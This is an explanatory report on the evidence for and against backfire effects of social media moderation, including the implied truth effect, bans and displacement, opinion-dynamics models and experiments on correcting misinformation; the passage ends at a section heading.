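# When Online Moderation Backfires: Exposure to Opposing Views, the Implied Truth Effect and the Evidence Since

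## What counts as a moderation measure backfiring

A moderation measure backfires when it increases the belief or behaviour that its designers wanted to reduce, compared with what would have happened without it. Researchers call this a backfire effect, or sometimes a boomerang effect. In 2018 the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues reported that Republicans whom they had paid to follow a liberal Twitter bot became more conservative. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that warnings on some false headlines led readers to rate false headlines without warnings as more accurate.

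If warnings and bans regularly backfired, platforms would do better to leave false and abusive posts alone. But a backfire is easy to report by mistake, because the term covers several quite different outcomes, and beliefs and behaviour change for many reasons unrelated to moderation.

### The measures and their aims

Moderation is what a platform does about posts and accounts it considers false, abusive or otherwise harmful. Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* groups the measures on Facebook, Instagram and Threads into three categories, "remove, reduce, inform", which also fit most other platforms fairly well.

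Informing covers warning labels and corrections. A warning label is a short notice on a post, such as "disputed" or "false", meant to make readers believe and share the post less. That drop in belief or sharing is the warning effect. Some labels are more forceful than others. Polny and Wihbey, who traced Facebook's designs up to 2021, describe a move from plain text banners to screens that cover a post until the user clicks through. A correction explains what is wrong with the claim. Professional fact-checkers write many corrections, and on some platforms users write them too, as community notes. These notes appear under a post once raters who usually disagree with one another find them helpful.

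Reducing means hiding or down-ranking a post, so that it stays up but appears lower in people's feeds or somewhere harder to find. The aim is to limit how many people see the post, rather than to change what they think of it. Lyons (2017), a Facebook product manager, wrote in *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles* that demoted stories typically lost 80 per cent of their traffic. Demotion was also meant to reduce the income of spammers who invent stories for advertising money, since they earn less when fewer people click.

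Removal takes down a post. Meta removes misinformation only in limited cases, such as claims likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with voting. A ban shuts down an account or a whole community, temporarily or permanently, as much to prevent further posts as to punish past ones.

Counter-attitudinal exposure means seeing political content that conflicts with one's own views. This report includes it among moderation measures because its advocates offer it as a remedy for polarization, and the bot experiment is the best-known evidence against it. It is not moderation in the ordinary sense, since nobody loses a post or an account.

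Platforms combine these measures, which makes their separate effects harder to measure. Meta used to stop its recommendation systems from promoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false, so a labelled post also lost readers. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* that posts with community notes do not get the same treatment. A difference in how far the two kinds of post spread could therefore reflect Meta's recommendations as well as the wording of the label or note.

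A measure can also do damage without backfiring. Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* that efforts to curb toxic behaviour may discourage harmless participation too. That damage could be serious, but if toxicity fell, the measure still achieved its aim.

### Four kinds of backfire

In the simplest kind of backfire, a label makes people more likely to believe the item it is attached to. Suppose a post claims that a city's tap water is unsafe, and 30 per cent of people who see it without a label believe it, compared with 36 per cent of those who see it labelled "false". The bot result is similar, although it involved no label, because exposure to opposing views hardened opinions it might have softened.

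Labels can also change belief in items that carry no label. Pennycook and colleagues point out that inventing a story takes far less work than checking one, so coverage, the share of false items that fact-checkers check and label, is bound to be low. Community notes have a similar gap. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, puts the share of notes on X that are published at around 10 per cent. A reader who sees no warning on a story may think either that nobody has checked it or that somebody has checked it and found it sound. The implied truth effect is a rise in belief in unlabelled items, or in sharing of them, because other items carry warnings. It is one example of a spillover, which is any effect of a measure on items or people it wasn't applied to.

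This spillover does not necessarily outweigh the benefit of the labels. Suppose two of ten false headlines are labelled. Belief in each labelled headline falls by 10 percentage points, a total of 20, and belief in each of the other eight rises by 2, a total of 16. Readers who see all ten end up slightly better informed. If the rise were 3 points instead, the total would be 24 and the labels would do net harm. Whether labels do net harm therefore depends on the size of the implied truth effect, the size of the warning effect and the share of false headlines that are labelled.

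A third way a measure can backfire is by making the punished user behave worse afterwards. Suppose a user who writes ten insults a week is suspended for a week, comes back angry and starts writing fifteen, while similar users who were not suspended continue to write ten. In the research on bans that Tessa and colleagues review, many users leave or become less toxic, while smaller groups may become more toxic for a time. Because the same ban can have both effects, an average fall in toxicity can hide a backfire among a minority, and a study of only the angriest users would miss the overall improvement.

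Finally, the behaviour may move elsewhere. Suppose a platform closes a forum whose members wrote 500 abusive comments a day, and some of them regroup on an unmoderated site and write 700 a day there. A researcher who counted comments only on the first platform would record a complete success, even though the total had risen. If the members wrote only 200 a day on the new site, some of the abuse would have moved, but the total would still have fallen. Even 700 comments could do less harm than the original 500 if far fewer people read them, so a study of displacement has to state whether it counts posts or the people who see them.

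### Compared with what?

Suppose 20 per cent of a platform's users believe the tap-water rumour on Monday. The platform then labels the post, and by Friday belief has risen to 30 per cent among people who saw the label and 35 per cent among people who didn't. The label probably kept belief 5 points lower than it would otherwise have been, although the rise from 20 to 30 per cent would look like a backfire without the comparison.

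No one can observe the same person, or the same society, both with a measure and without it. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, note that scientists call this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Researchers use a comparison group, or control group, to stand in for the missing case, but a badly chosen group is almost as misleading as having none. Tessa and colleagues cite a finding by Zannettou from 2021 that posts with warning labels received more engagement than posts without them. The labels may have attracted attention, or the platform may have been labelling posts that were already popular, and simply comparing the two sets of posts cannot show which explanation is right.

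Random assignment deals with this problem. A computer decides at random who gets the measure. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, temper and everything else, including traits nobody recorded. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the measure.

In a hypothetical trial, researchers recruit 2,000 people and offer a randomly chosen half of them money to follow an account from the other political side. A month later, everyone rates their hostility to the other party from 0 to 100. The average is 50 in the control group and 52 in the group offered money. This 2-point gap is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not a person takes it up.

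But only 500 of the 1,000 accepted. If the offer had no effect on those who declined, and nobody in the control group followed the account, the whole gap must have come from the half who followed it. The effect on them was therefore 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points. This is the complier effect, the estimated effect on people who took up the treatment because they were assigned to it. Comparing the 500 followers with the 500 refusers would not give the same answer, because people who accept such an offer may well have already been less hostile.

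A four-point effect on an invented scale is hard to interpret, so researchers often divide effects by the standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average. If the standard deviation here is 20 points, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.1 standard deviations and the complier effect is 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. That is a small change for one person, but it could matter across a country.

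There remains the matter of chance, since two random groups will never have exactly the same average. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range around the estimate, built by a method that captures the true effect in about 95 of every 100 trials. In the invented trial the range for the intent-to-treat effect runs from 0.2 to 3.8 points. All of it lies above zero, so "backfire" is a fair description. Other versions of the trial could have ended differently:

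| People in each group | Difference in hostility | 95% confidence interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +2.0 | 0.2 to 3.8 | Backfire |
| 20,000 | −1.0 | −1.4 to −0.6 | Small benefit |
| 20,000 | +0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 | Null result: any effect is tiny |
| 100 | +2.0 | −3.5 to 7.5 | Inconclusive |

Loose wording obscures the difference between a small benefit, a null result and a backfire. "It did not backfire" is true of the first two, and "it did not work" could describe the last two. The difference matters because a platform has reason to keep a measure with a small benefit, could drop one with no effect at little loss, and ought to stop one that backfires. The trial with 100 people in each group does not show which of these a platform should do. Its interval includes zero, so people often report a result like it as "no effect", but it is equally compatible with a useful benefit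 and with a backfire larger than the one in the first row.

A backfire that appears in only one subgroup, such as one party or age group, may be due to chance. If a measure has no effect and researchers test it separately in twenty groups, they should expect one of the twenty 95% confidence intervals to exclude zero by luck. A subgroup backfire is more convincing when the researchers predicted it beforehand or a second study finds it again.

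Randomization also leaves some problems unsolved. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention uneven drop-out. If the people most annoyed by the account quit the study, the results will understate the annoyance it caused. Users also affect one another. When people who see a label stop sharing a rumour, their friends in the control group see less of it too, which shrinks the measured gap between the groups. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Facebook let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had done so. It produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through the users' friends, so a comparison of individuals alone would have missed most of the effect. Such interactions can also dampen or even reverse an effect. A month-long trial that finds a backfire in individuals is therefore good evidence about those individuals in that month,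 but weaker evidence about how years of the same policy would affect a whole platform.

### Facebook's disputed tag and the policies since

After the 2016 US election, Facebook began sending suspect stories to outside fact-checkers and flagging those they judged fake as disputed, with a link to the reasons (Mosseri 2016, *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News*). It dropped the tag a year later. Lyons cited academic research suggesting that a strong image such as a red flag could entrench beliefs, and reported that false stories drew fewer shares when Facebook showed related articles beside them instead. Facebook staff quoted by The Washington Times (2017) added that readers needed too many clicks to learn what was false. Stewart, the company's head of product design, wrote in *Navigating ethical design in tech* (2019) that flagging had in many cases drawn more attention to the material. These reasons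 do not show that the tag backfired, because the comparison Lyons reported was with related articles, not with no tag, and Stewart gave no figures. In January 2025 Meta announced an end to outside fact-checking in the United States, and its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, describes notes from users in its place. Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* adds that the company would stop demoting fact-checked posts for Americans, apart from certain hoaxes. Meta's *How fact-checking works* says the company still relies on certified independent fact-checkers elsewhere. A test of notes in sixteen Latin American countries leaves that arrangement unchanged for now (Buenos Aires Times, September 2026, *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*). X also uses Community Notes, and DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, found that six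 AI note writers run by X itself dominate the programme. Human raters still decide which notes appear widely (Miller, Baxter and colleagues 2026, *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*). X is also testing automatic labels for posts that may be AI-generated (Hutchinson, November 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*).

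## Theory: why a measure might increase what it targets

In a model by Pennycook and colleagues, the implied truth effect arises even in an entirely rational reader with no party loyalty or wounded pride. This reader believes unlabelled false headlines more once other headlines carry warnings.

### What a missing warning tells a rational reader

The model is based on Bayes' rule, which determines how strongly a person should believe a claim after seeing new evidence. This depends on how strongly the person believed it before, and on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

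Before looking for a label, a reader thinks a headline has probability p of being true. The reader also thinks there is a probability c that fact-checkers examined it, and a probability e that the checkers reached the wrong verdict if they examined it. The derivation below follows Pennycook and colleagues' description of their model, but simplifies it by assuming that checkers examine true and false headlines equally often and make mistakes on both at the same rate.

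Checkers attach a warning when they examine a headline and judge it false. A true headline therefore gets a warning with probability ce, and a false one with probability c(1 − e). The chance of no warning is 1 − ce for a true headline and 1 − c(1 − e) for a false one. To find the belief after no warning, divide the share of headlines that are true and unlabelled by the share that are unlabelled:

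belief after no warning = p(1 − ce) / [p(1 − ce) + (1 − p)(1 − c(1 − e))]

The same steps give the belief after a warning:

belief after a warning = pe / [pe + (1 − p)(1 − e)]

The checking rate c drops out of this formula, since a warning proves that somebody checked.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 headlines are true (p = 0.3), and checkers examine half of all the headlines (c = 0.5) and get one verdict in ten wrong (e = 0.1). They examine 150 true headlines and wrongly flag 15. They examine 350 false ones and flag 315. Of the 330 headlines with warnings, 15 are true, so belief after a warning is about 0.05. The headlines without warnings comprise 285 true and 385 false ones, so belief after no warning is 285 ÷ 670, or 0.43, up from 0.30 at the start. If the checkers examine only 5 per cent of headlines, belief after no warning is 0.31, because a missing warning is then only weak evidence that a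 headline is true.

Pennycook and colleagues state the result for any prior and any beliefs about checking and error. The version here requires c to be above zero and e to be below one half, and some readers may well not meet the second condition. If someone thinks checkers get 60 per cent of verdicts wrong on a certain kind of story, a warning raises that person's belief in such a story from 0.3 to 0.39. Distrust of checkers can therefore make a warning backfire directly, even when the reader is rational. In a 2019 draft, Pennycook and colleagues called the implied truth effect "the necessary consequence of Bayesian belief updating". Their published article makes the safer claim that such updating "can lead to" the effect.

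Labels on verified headlines remove the ambiguity. If checkers stamp true headlines "TRUE" as well as false ones "FALSE", an unlabelled headline is one that nobody examined. True and false headlines escape examination with the same probability, 1 − c, which cancels:

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − c)] = p

The reader's estimate is back at 0.3. When Pennycook and colleagues added "TRUE" stamps in an experiment, the implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. The model predicts that the effect would disappear, but not that it would reverse.

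The cancellation works only if checkers examine true and false headlines equally often. In the experiment, three-quarters of each kind carried a stamp, but real fact-checkers concentrate on suspect stories, the kind Facebook sent them. If they examine half of the false headlines but a fifth of the true ones, and readers know it, belief in an unlabelled headline is 0.43 with warnings alone and 0.41 with both kinds of label, so the "TRUE" stamps barely help.

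### Why net harm needs a mistaken reader

In this model, whether the implied truth effect outweighs the warning effect depends on how well the reader knows the coverage. The calculation below is this report's own and uses the formulas above with p = 0.3 and e = 0.1.

If checkers examine only 5 per cent of headlines and a reader knows this, the reader will see warnings on 4.5 per cent of the false ones. The reader's belief is 0.045 in false headlines with warnings and 0.309 in those without. The average over all false headlines is 0.297, slightly below the 0.300 it would be with no labels. The average falls further as checkers examine more headlines.

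This holds at any level of coverage. If a reader is right about p, c and e, their average belief across all headlines must equal the share that are true, and labels do not change that share. Informative labels raise average belief in true headlines, so they must lower it for false ones. Among false headlines, the fall in belief in the labelled ones therefore outweighs the rise in the unlabelled ones.

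The result changes once the reader is wrong about how much checking goes on:

| Checking rate the reader assumes | Actual checking rate | Belief in unlabelled headlines | Average belief in false headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels in use | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.31 | 0.297 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The reader in the bottom row assumes that every unlabelled headline had an even chance of being caught, although almost none did. For this reader, warnings do net harm unless about a third of false headlines actually carry one.

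Pennycook and colleagues estimate from their data that warnings raise average belief in false news if fact-checkers label fewer than one-third of false headlines. This matches the one-third in the example only by coincidence, but the example does reveal an assumption behind their estimate. In their second experiment, they told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75 per cent of the headlines. Applying the resulting effect to a platform that labels very few false posts means assuming that its users still think coverage is high. Pennycook and colleagues concede that the effect may be smaller where people believe that most headlines go unchecked.

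Delay can mislead readers in the same way. According to a leaked email cited by Pennycook and colleagues, in 2017 Facebook took over three days to tag a story after fact-checkers disputed it. Readers who assume that an untagged story has passed a fact-check are most likely to be wrong in those first days, when the story is new.

Removing posts can also backfire, because readers have to guess what was removed. *When do Misinformation Policies (not) Work?* (2022) models people trying to learn which of two political positions is correct. They agree on how much of the news is misinformation but not on which side it favours. A regulator who is probably but not certainly right about the truth deletes some of the misinformation. People know this happens but cannot see which side's news is deleted. Rational readers on each side can then suppose that the regulator is deleting news that favours their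 own side, so they discount the news that contradicts them. In this model, removal always makes a rational population less likely to learn the truth, but it helps a naive population, whose members take news at face value and average their friends' opinions. Because the backfire arises when people cannot see what was deleted, a platform should be able to reduce it by publishing what it removes.

### Explanations from psychology

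In the rational accounts, a measure backfires because of what readers believe about the fact-checkers or the regulator. Psychologists have proposed other explanations, and several of them predict the same overall result, an increase in what the measure targeted. More specific observations are needed to tell them apart.

Counterarguing is the oldest explanation in this debate. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, proposed that people with strong opinions accept confirming evidence at face value and examine disconfirming evidence critically. They gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two purported studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, one on each side. Both camps found the study that supported their view more convincing, and both reported moving further in the direction they already leaned. The political scientists Charles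 Taber and Milton Lodge developed the idea for politics as motivated reasoning, in which people work to rebut whatever threatens the views they want to keep. Someone who rebuts a correction may end up with more reasons for the false belief than before.

The capital punishment study is weaker evidence for a backfire than its fame suggests. Every participant read both studies, so there was no comparison group that read nothing, and participants reported their own attitude change. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four further studies and again found polarization on capital punishment when people reported their own change. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguished between people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one and people who started neutral and picked a side. Only the first group had polarized in a worrying sense, and such people were uncommon.

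If counterarguing causes a backfire, the backfire should appear where a measure threatens something the reader wants to believe. Warnings should therefore be least effective on concordant headlines, those that favour the reader's own side, and readers asked to write down their thoughts should produce objections. Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings worked better on concordant headlines than on discordant ones. That counts against motivated reasoning, at least for short labels, but a one-word label gives a reader very little to argue with, so the result may not hold for long corrections.

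Reactance, a term the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1966, is resistance to being controlled. People who feel that someone is taking away a freedom want it back, and may do the forbidden thing to prove that they can. The Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada gives reactance as a reason why warning labels may make people believe a false claim more stubbornly. But it describes people who entrench when they feel their beliefs are under challenge, and counterarguing would look the same. An experimenter could distinguish the two by keeping the information fixed and changing only the tone. "Do not share this post" and "checkers found no evidence for this post" point to the same fault, but only the command should provoke reactance. It should do so even on topics with no political side and among people who trust the checkers. An effect among those people would also rule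 out the rational distrust described above.

Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Judging Truth*, a review of research on how people decide what is true, describes such judgments as inferences from several cues, including base rates, which correspond to the prior in the Bayesian model, and feelings, such as the ease with which a statement comes to mind. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* that seeing a fabricated headline once made people rate it as more accurate, both in the same session and a week later. This happened even when the headline carried a label saying that fact-checkers contested it.

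That last result doesn't show that labels backfire, because people who see a headline without a label also become more familiar with it. A backfire would have to appear in a comparison between those people and people who saw the same headline with a label. A label increases familiarity further only if it adds exposure, for instance by making readers stop at a story they would have scrolled past. A correction can do the same by repeating the claim to people who had never seen it. Timing can help distinguish this mechanism from counterarguing and reactance, which should show up at once. A warning should lower belief while readers remember it, and any backfire from familiarity should emerge later, once they have forgotten the warning but still find the claim familiar.

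An explanation based on attention applies more to sharing than to belief. People may know that a story is dubious and still share it because they were not thinking about accuracy. Pennycook and colleagues mention that people deciding what to post may also care about what friends will think and which group the post shows they belong to. A public rebuke could draw attention to both concerns, so that the user thinks about saving face and less about whether the next link is reliable. If so, the quality of what the user shares should drop, even on unrelated topics, while their privately measured beliefs stay the same. A reminder to consider accuracy should reverse the drop.

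Such reminders, known as accuracy nudges, could also backfire. *When do Misinformation Policies (not) Work?* gives the example of a safe and effective vaccine promoted with wildly exaggerated claims. The claims are false but lead naive readers to the right conclusion. A nudge makes those readers reject the exaggerations along with some accurate reports that look similar, which can move them towards thinking the vaccine is unsafe.

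### Who is left after a ban

A ban can raise the rate of abuse in a community without making anybody more abusive. In a hypothetical forum, 100 members each write ten comments a day. Eighty are moderates, who write one abusive comment in ten, and twenty are hardliners, who write five in ten. Together they write 180 abusive comments out of 1,000, or 18 per cent. The platform then closes the forum, and 15 of the hardliners but only 15 of the moderates regroup on another site. If they behave as before, they write 90 abusive comments out of 300, or 30 per cent. The rate has risen by two-thirds, although the amount of abuse has halved.

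Hardliners might also become more extreme because they hear fewer objections once moderates leave. To distinguish this from a change in the group's average caused only by the moderates' departure, researchers have to follow the same accounts from the old site to the new one. If the departure explains everything, the individual accounts will show no change. Reactance against the ban would raise abuse from those accounts soon after the closure, whereas the influence of a more extreme group would build gradually.

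### Models in which contact repels

The effects are more complicated in groups, because each person's reaction changes what others see. Opinion-dynamics models try to capture this by simulating a population of agents, each with a numerical opinion, and applying a rule for how contact changes it. In many of these models, contact can only draw opinions together, and only if they are already fairly close, an assumption known as bounded confidence. Exposure to opposing views may then have no effect, but it cannot push opinions further apart. To produce a backfire, modellers add repulsion, so that contact with too distant an opinion moves an agent's own opinion further away from it.

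Araújo (2026), in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, used this idea to compare ways of filling a social media feed. "Multiplex" means that the same agents meet through more than one network, here an offline and an online one. The standard simulation has 200 agents who move at random over a square map and hold opinions between −1 and 1. Offline, each agent drifts towards the average opinion of the neighbours whose opinions differ from its own by less than 0.3. Online, each agent has ten attention slots that show other agents' content, which the platform keeps replacing. Because attention is limited, a share λ of the influence on an agent comes from the platform and the remaining 1 − λ comes from neighbours.

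Under the online rule, content less than 0.3 away from an agent's opinion attracts the agent, content between 0.3 and 0.9 away has no effect, and more distant content repels the agent with a force of 0.4 times the gap. Araújo then varied how the platform picks content. A similarity feed favours content close to the agent's opinion, a neutral feed ignores opinion, and a controversy feed favours content about 0.8 away.

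Without repulsion, the simulations match the familiar account of echo chambers. Agents who meet only their neighbours form about seven separate opinion clusters. Adding random online links reduces these to three or four, while a feed based on similarity keeps the agents fragmented and hides the disagreement from them.

Repulsion reverses the ranking of the feeds. Araújo measured polarization by the variance of opinions, which reaches its maximum of 1 when half the agents sit at each extreme. With 60 per cent of influence coming from the platform, polarization ended at 0.66 under the similarity feed, 0.89 under the controversy feed and 0.98 under the neutral feed. In this version of the model, opening up a like-minded feed, the usual remedy for echo chambers, therefore increases polarization.

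A simplified calculation explains why. In the later stages the population has split into two equal blocs, at opinions y and −y, so the gap between them is 2y. Posts from an agent's own bloc have no effect, because the agent already agrees with them. Posts from the other bloc repel. Let q be the share of an agent's slots that show the other bloc. Each bloc then moves outwards at a speed of

λ × q × 0.4 × 2y

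and the design of the feed enters only through q. Under the neutral feed q is always one half. With λ at 0.6, the blocs travel from 0.6, roughly where they form, to the extremes at 1 in about two units of the model's time. Under the similarity feed q starts at 0.008 and shrinks as the blocs separate, and the same journey would take about 850 units. The simulations ran for 80. Under the controversy feed nearly every slot shows the other bloc at first, so the blocs separate twice as fast as under the neutral feed. They slow to a crawl near the extremes, where the other side is too distant to match the gap that the platform favours.

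The similarity feed only delays the outcome, because nothing in the simplified model pulls the blocs back together and q never quite reaches zero. The ranking of the three feeds did not change with the number of slots or the speed at which the platform refilled them. It also held when Araújo gave all agents equal influence or increased the population to 1,600.

These checks show that the result follows from the model's assumptions, and comparing runs with and without repulsion shows that repulsion is responsible. They cannot show that distant opinions repel people, because Araújo built that into the model. Araújo acknowledges that this assumption is contested. The supporting study followed adolescents' taste in clothes, and controlled laboratory experiments have found little evidence that people move away from views they dislike. Araújo fitted none of the parameters to data, so a unit of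 model time does not correspond to any number of days and the 0.98 is not a forecast for any real platform. Agents also react to everything that appears in their slots, whereas real users scroll past much of what they see.

Araújo offers the model as a possible explanation of the 2018 Twitter bot experiment. It fits the direction of the result among Republicans, but it cannot explain why the shift was clear among them and not among Democrats, since both blocs in the model follow identical rules. Perhaps most usefully, Araújo suggests that future field experiments measure beforehand how distant a view each participant is willing to consider. If repulsion is real, exposure to the other side should push people with a narrow range further away and draw those with a wide range closer, and the average effect across both groups could be positive or negative.

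## Experiments on corrections

If people argue against corrections they dislike, a correction should backfire mainly among those who want the false claim to be true. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) reported this pattern in *When Corrections Fail*, and journalists soon cited the paper as proof that facts do not change minds.

The two political scientists ran five experiments in 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. Each student read a mock news article in which a public figure made a dubious claim. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that also corrected the claim. All the students then rated their agreement with the claim from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In two of the five experiments, the correction increased belief in the claim among students whose politics inclined them to accept it.

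### The Iraq weapons article

In the first experiment, 130 students read that President George W. Bush had defended the Iraq war at a campaign stop in 2004, warning that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. The corrected version added a CIA report's conclusion that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons when the United States invaded in 2003 and no programme to make them. The students then rated a statement that Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles just before the invasion, but that Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed the weapons before US forces arrived.

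Among the 33 conservatives, 32 per cent of those who saw no correction agreed with the statement, against 64 per cent of those who saw one. Among the other 97 students agreement fell from 22 to 13 per cent. Nyhan and Reifler also fitted a line to everyone's answers, with ideology running from −3 (strongly liberal) to 3 (strongly conservative). On the five-point scale, the effect of the correction was

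0.24 + 0.36 × ideology

so it lowered belief by about 0.8 points among the most liberal students and raised it by about 1.3 among the most conservative.

This result depends on very few people. If the 33 conservatives were split about evenly between the two versions, a gap of 32 percentage points is about five students, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval is zero to 64 points. The fitted line is statistically stronger because it uses all 130 students, but it assumes that the effect changes steadily from left to right, so liberals' answers affect the estimate for conservatives.

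Nyhan and Reifler doubted that distrust of the press could explain the backfire, since people who distrust a source should ignore it. That is true of readers who think the press is uninformative, but those who think it is wrong more often than right would move away from what the correction says, as in the Bayesian model of warnings. In the second round of experiments, with 197 students, Nyhan and Reifler randomly credited the articles to the New York Times or FoxNews.com, and the name made no detectable difference. They conceded that changing the title at the top of the page may have been too subtle.

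The second round included another test on Iraq, and this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the war had become less important to conservatives by 2006, or that the Bush administration had moved on to other justifications. They also mentioned the wording, which seems at least as likely an explanation, because the new statement left out the part about hiding or destroying the weapons. In 2005 a student could accept that Iraq had no stockpiles on the day of the invasion and still agree that Saddam Hussein had got rid of them just before it.

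The other backfire concerned the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. Among 60 conservatives, 36 per cent of those who saw no correction agreed with the claim, compared with 67 per cent of those who saw one. Among everyone else, agreement was slightly lower with the correction (28 per cent) than without it (31 per cent). This correction also left some room for the claim, because it granted that there had been "recent increases" before reporting that revenue had dropped after the cuts.

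Correcting the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research reduced belief in it among centrists and conservatives but had no detectable effect on liberals, the group expected to resist the correction. The fifth experiment, on a claim in a Michael Moore film about the war in Afghanistan, found no significant effect and appears only in a footnote.

### Larger tests

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested for the effect on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 participants. They chose polarized issues, where a backfire should be most likely, and found none. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), the participants were online workers who read misleading statements by politicians of both parties. Corrections moved liberals significantly towards the facts on 85 per cent of issues, moderates on 96 per cent and conservatives on 83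 per cent. Liberals and conservatives were therefore somewhat harder to correct than moderates, as motivated reasoning would suggest, but they did not move away from the facts.

In an earlier draft, Wood and Porter had tested 36 issues on 8,100 people and found one backfire, on Iraqi weapons (Poynter, 2016). One result in 36 could easily be chance. This one is harder to dismiss because it came up on the same issue as in 2005, but it too depended on how the researchers phrased the correction. If the Iraq backfire was ever real, it occurred only with particular wordings of one question.

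Another well-known case involved vaccines. In a 2012 national survey, Nyhan and Reifler compared a correction of the myth that the flu vaccine can give people flu with a message about the dangers of flu and with no message. The correction reduced belief in the myth but backfired on intentions, making people who were already worried about side effects less willing to get vaccinated. Haglin repeated the experiment in 2017 and did not find this backfire.

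Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, offered an explanation for why some studies find backfires and others don't. Many survey questions are unreliable, in that the same person gives different answers on different days. Someone with no settled view on whether Marmite contains meat might rate the claim 3 out of 10 today and 6 in three weeks' time. If that person read a correction in between, the change would look like a backfire.

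In two experiments, with 388 and 532 Americans, participants rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10 and rated them again three weeks later. One group read a correction of about 60 words after each first rating, and a control group read none. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found no backfire for any claim, whether they compared the corrected group with its own earlier ratings or with the control group. For the average claim in the first experiment, 13 per cent of the people who had read the correction still raised their rating by at least two points, but so did 24 per cent of those who had read nothing. A study without a control group would have counted all of the 13 per cent as backfires.

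Belief rose after a correction most often for claims on which the control group's answers were least stable (correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between reliability and the rate of increase). It was no more likely to rise for claims that participants considered important or believed strongly at the start. This is evidence against the idea that corrections backfire because people defend cherished beliefs, though it may not apply to committed conspiracy theorists, whom the researchers did not seek out.

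Unreliable answers make large chance differences between randomized groups more common, especially in small subgroups. These differences can go in either direction, because the unreliability affects both groups equally, but researchers are more likely to notice and publish the striking ones. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that every reported political backfire came from a subgroup, and that the subgroups differed from study to study. In an earlier review of 31 studies, they found that single questions made up half of all belief measures but accounted for 81 per cent of the reported backfires. Nyhan and Reifler's two results likewise each came from one question put to a few dozen conservatives.

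### Repeating the myth

A second line of research examined the worry that a correction makes a myth more familiar by repeating it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, trace this worry largely to an unpublished manuscript by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz. Participants read a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, they misremembered many of the myths as facts and viewed the vaccine more negatively than people who had not seen the flyer. A published study by Skurnik and other colleagues found similar memory errors, but only in older adults after three days, and it had no control group that saw nothing. On this basis, psychologists advised educators and journalists to avoid repeating myths.

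Tests by other researchers went against the advice. Cameron and colleagues used the same flyer, measured knowledge again after a week, and found that the version with myths and facts reduced misconceptions most, while a version with facts alone reduced them least. Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky also found that a correction worked better when it repeated the false claim, perhaps because readers see the conflict more clearly when the claim and its refutation are side by side. Swire and colleagues tested elderly people and delays of up to three weeks, since memory for a correction should be weakest under those conditions, and found that belief still stayed below its starting level.

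A correction adds the most familiarity when people have never met the myth before. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick tested this case in three experiments, with 1,718 participants in all, designed to favour a backfire. They picked claims that almost nobody knew and labelled the false ones "FALSE", with no explanation that people might remember. In the first experiment they waited a week before testing. They also asked questions that drew on the claim indirectly, because asking whether people believe a claim makes it familiar to the control group as well. The first experiment, which had somewhat too few participants, found a slight backfire. Together, the three experiments gave substantial evidence against one. People who saw only the correction did not hold stronger misconceptions than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction.

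Two later exceptions have not held up well. Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala reported in 2017 that a leaflet of vaccine myths and facts had backfired. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a repeat of that experiment that used several questions for each belief instead of one and measured beliefs before, just after and a week after the correction. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *Misinformation lingers in memory*, records that the repeat did not reproduce the effect at either later time. Autry and Duarte found a backfire when students read denials of things nobody had told them. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* suggests a plausible reason but did not test it directly. Readers may find an unprompted denial odd and infer that the denied claim has some basis. If so, the backfire comes from reasoning about why anyone would issue the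 denial and has little to do with familiarity.

Stephan Lewandowsky had earlier recommended that corrections avoid repeating myths, but he was later the lead author of a handbook that eased this concern. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (2020) advises readers not to hold back from debunking for fear of a backfire.

### Corrections that work and fade

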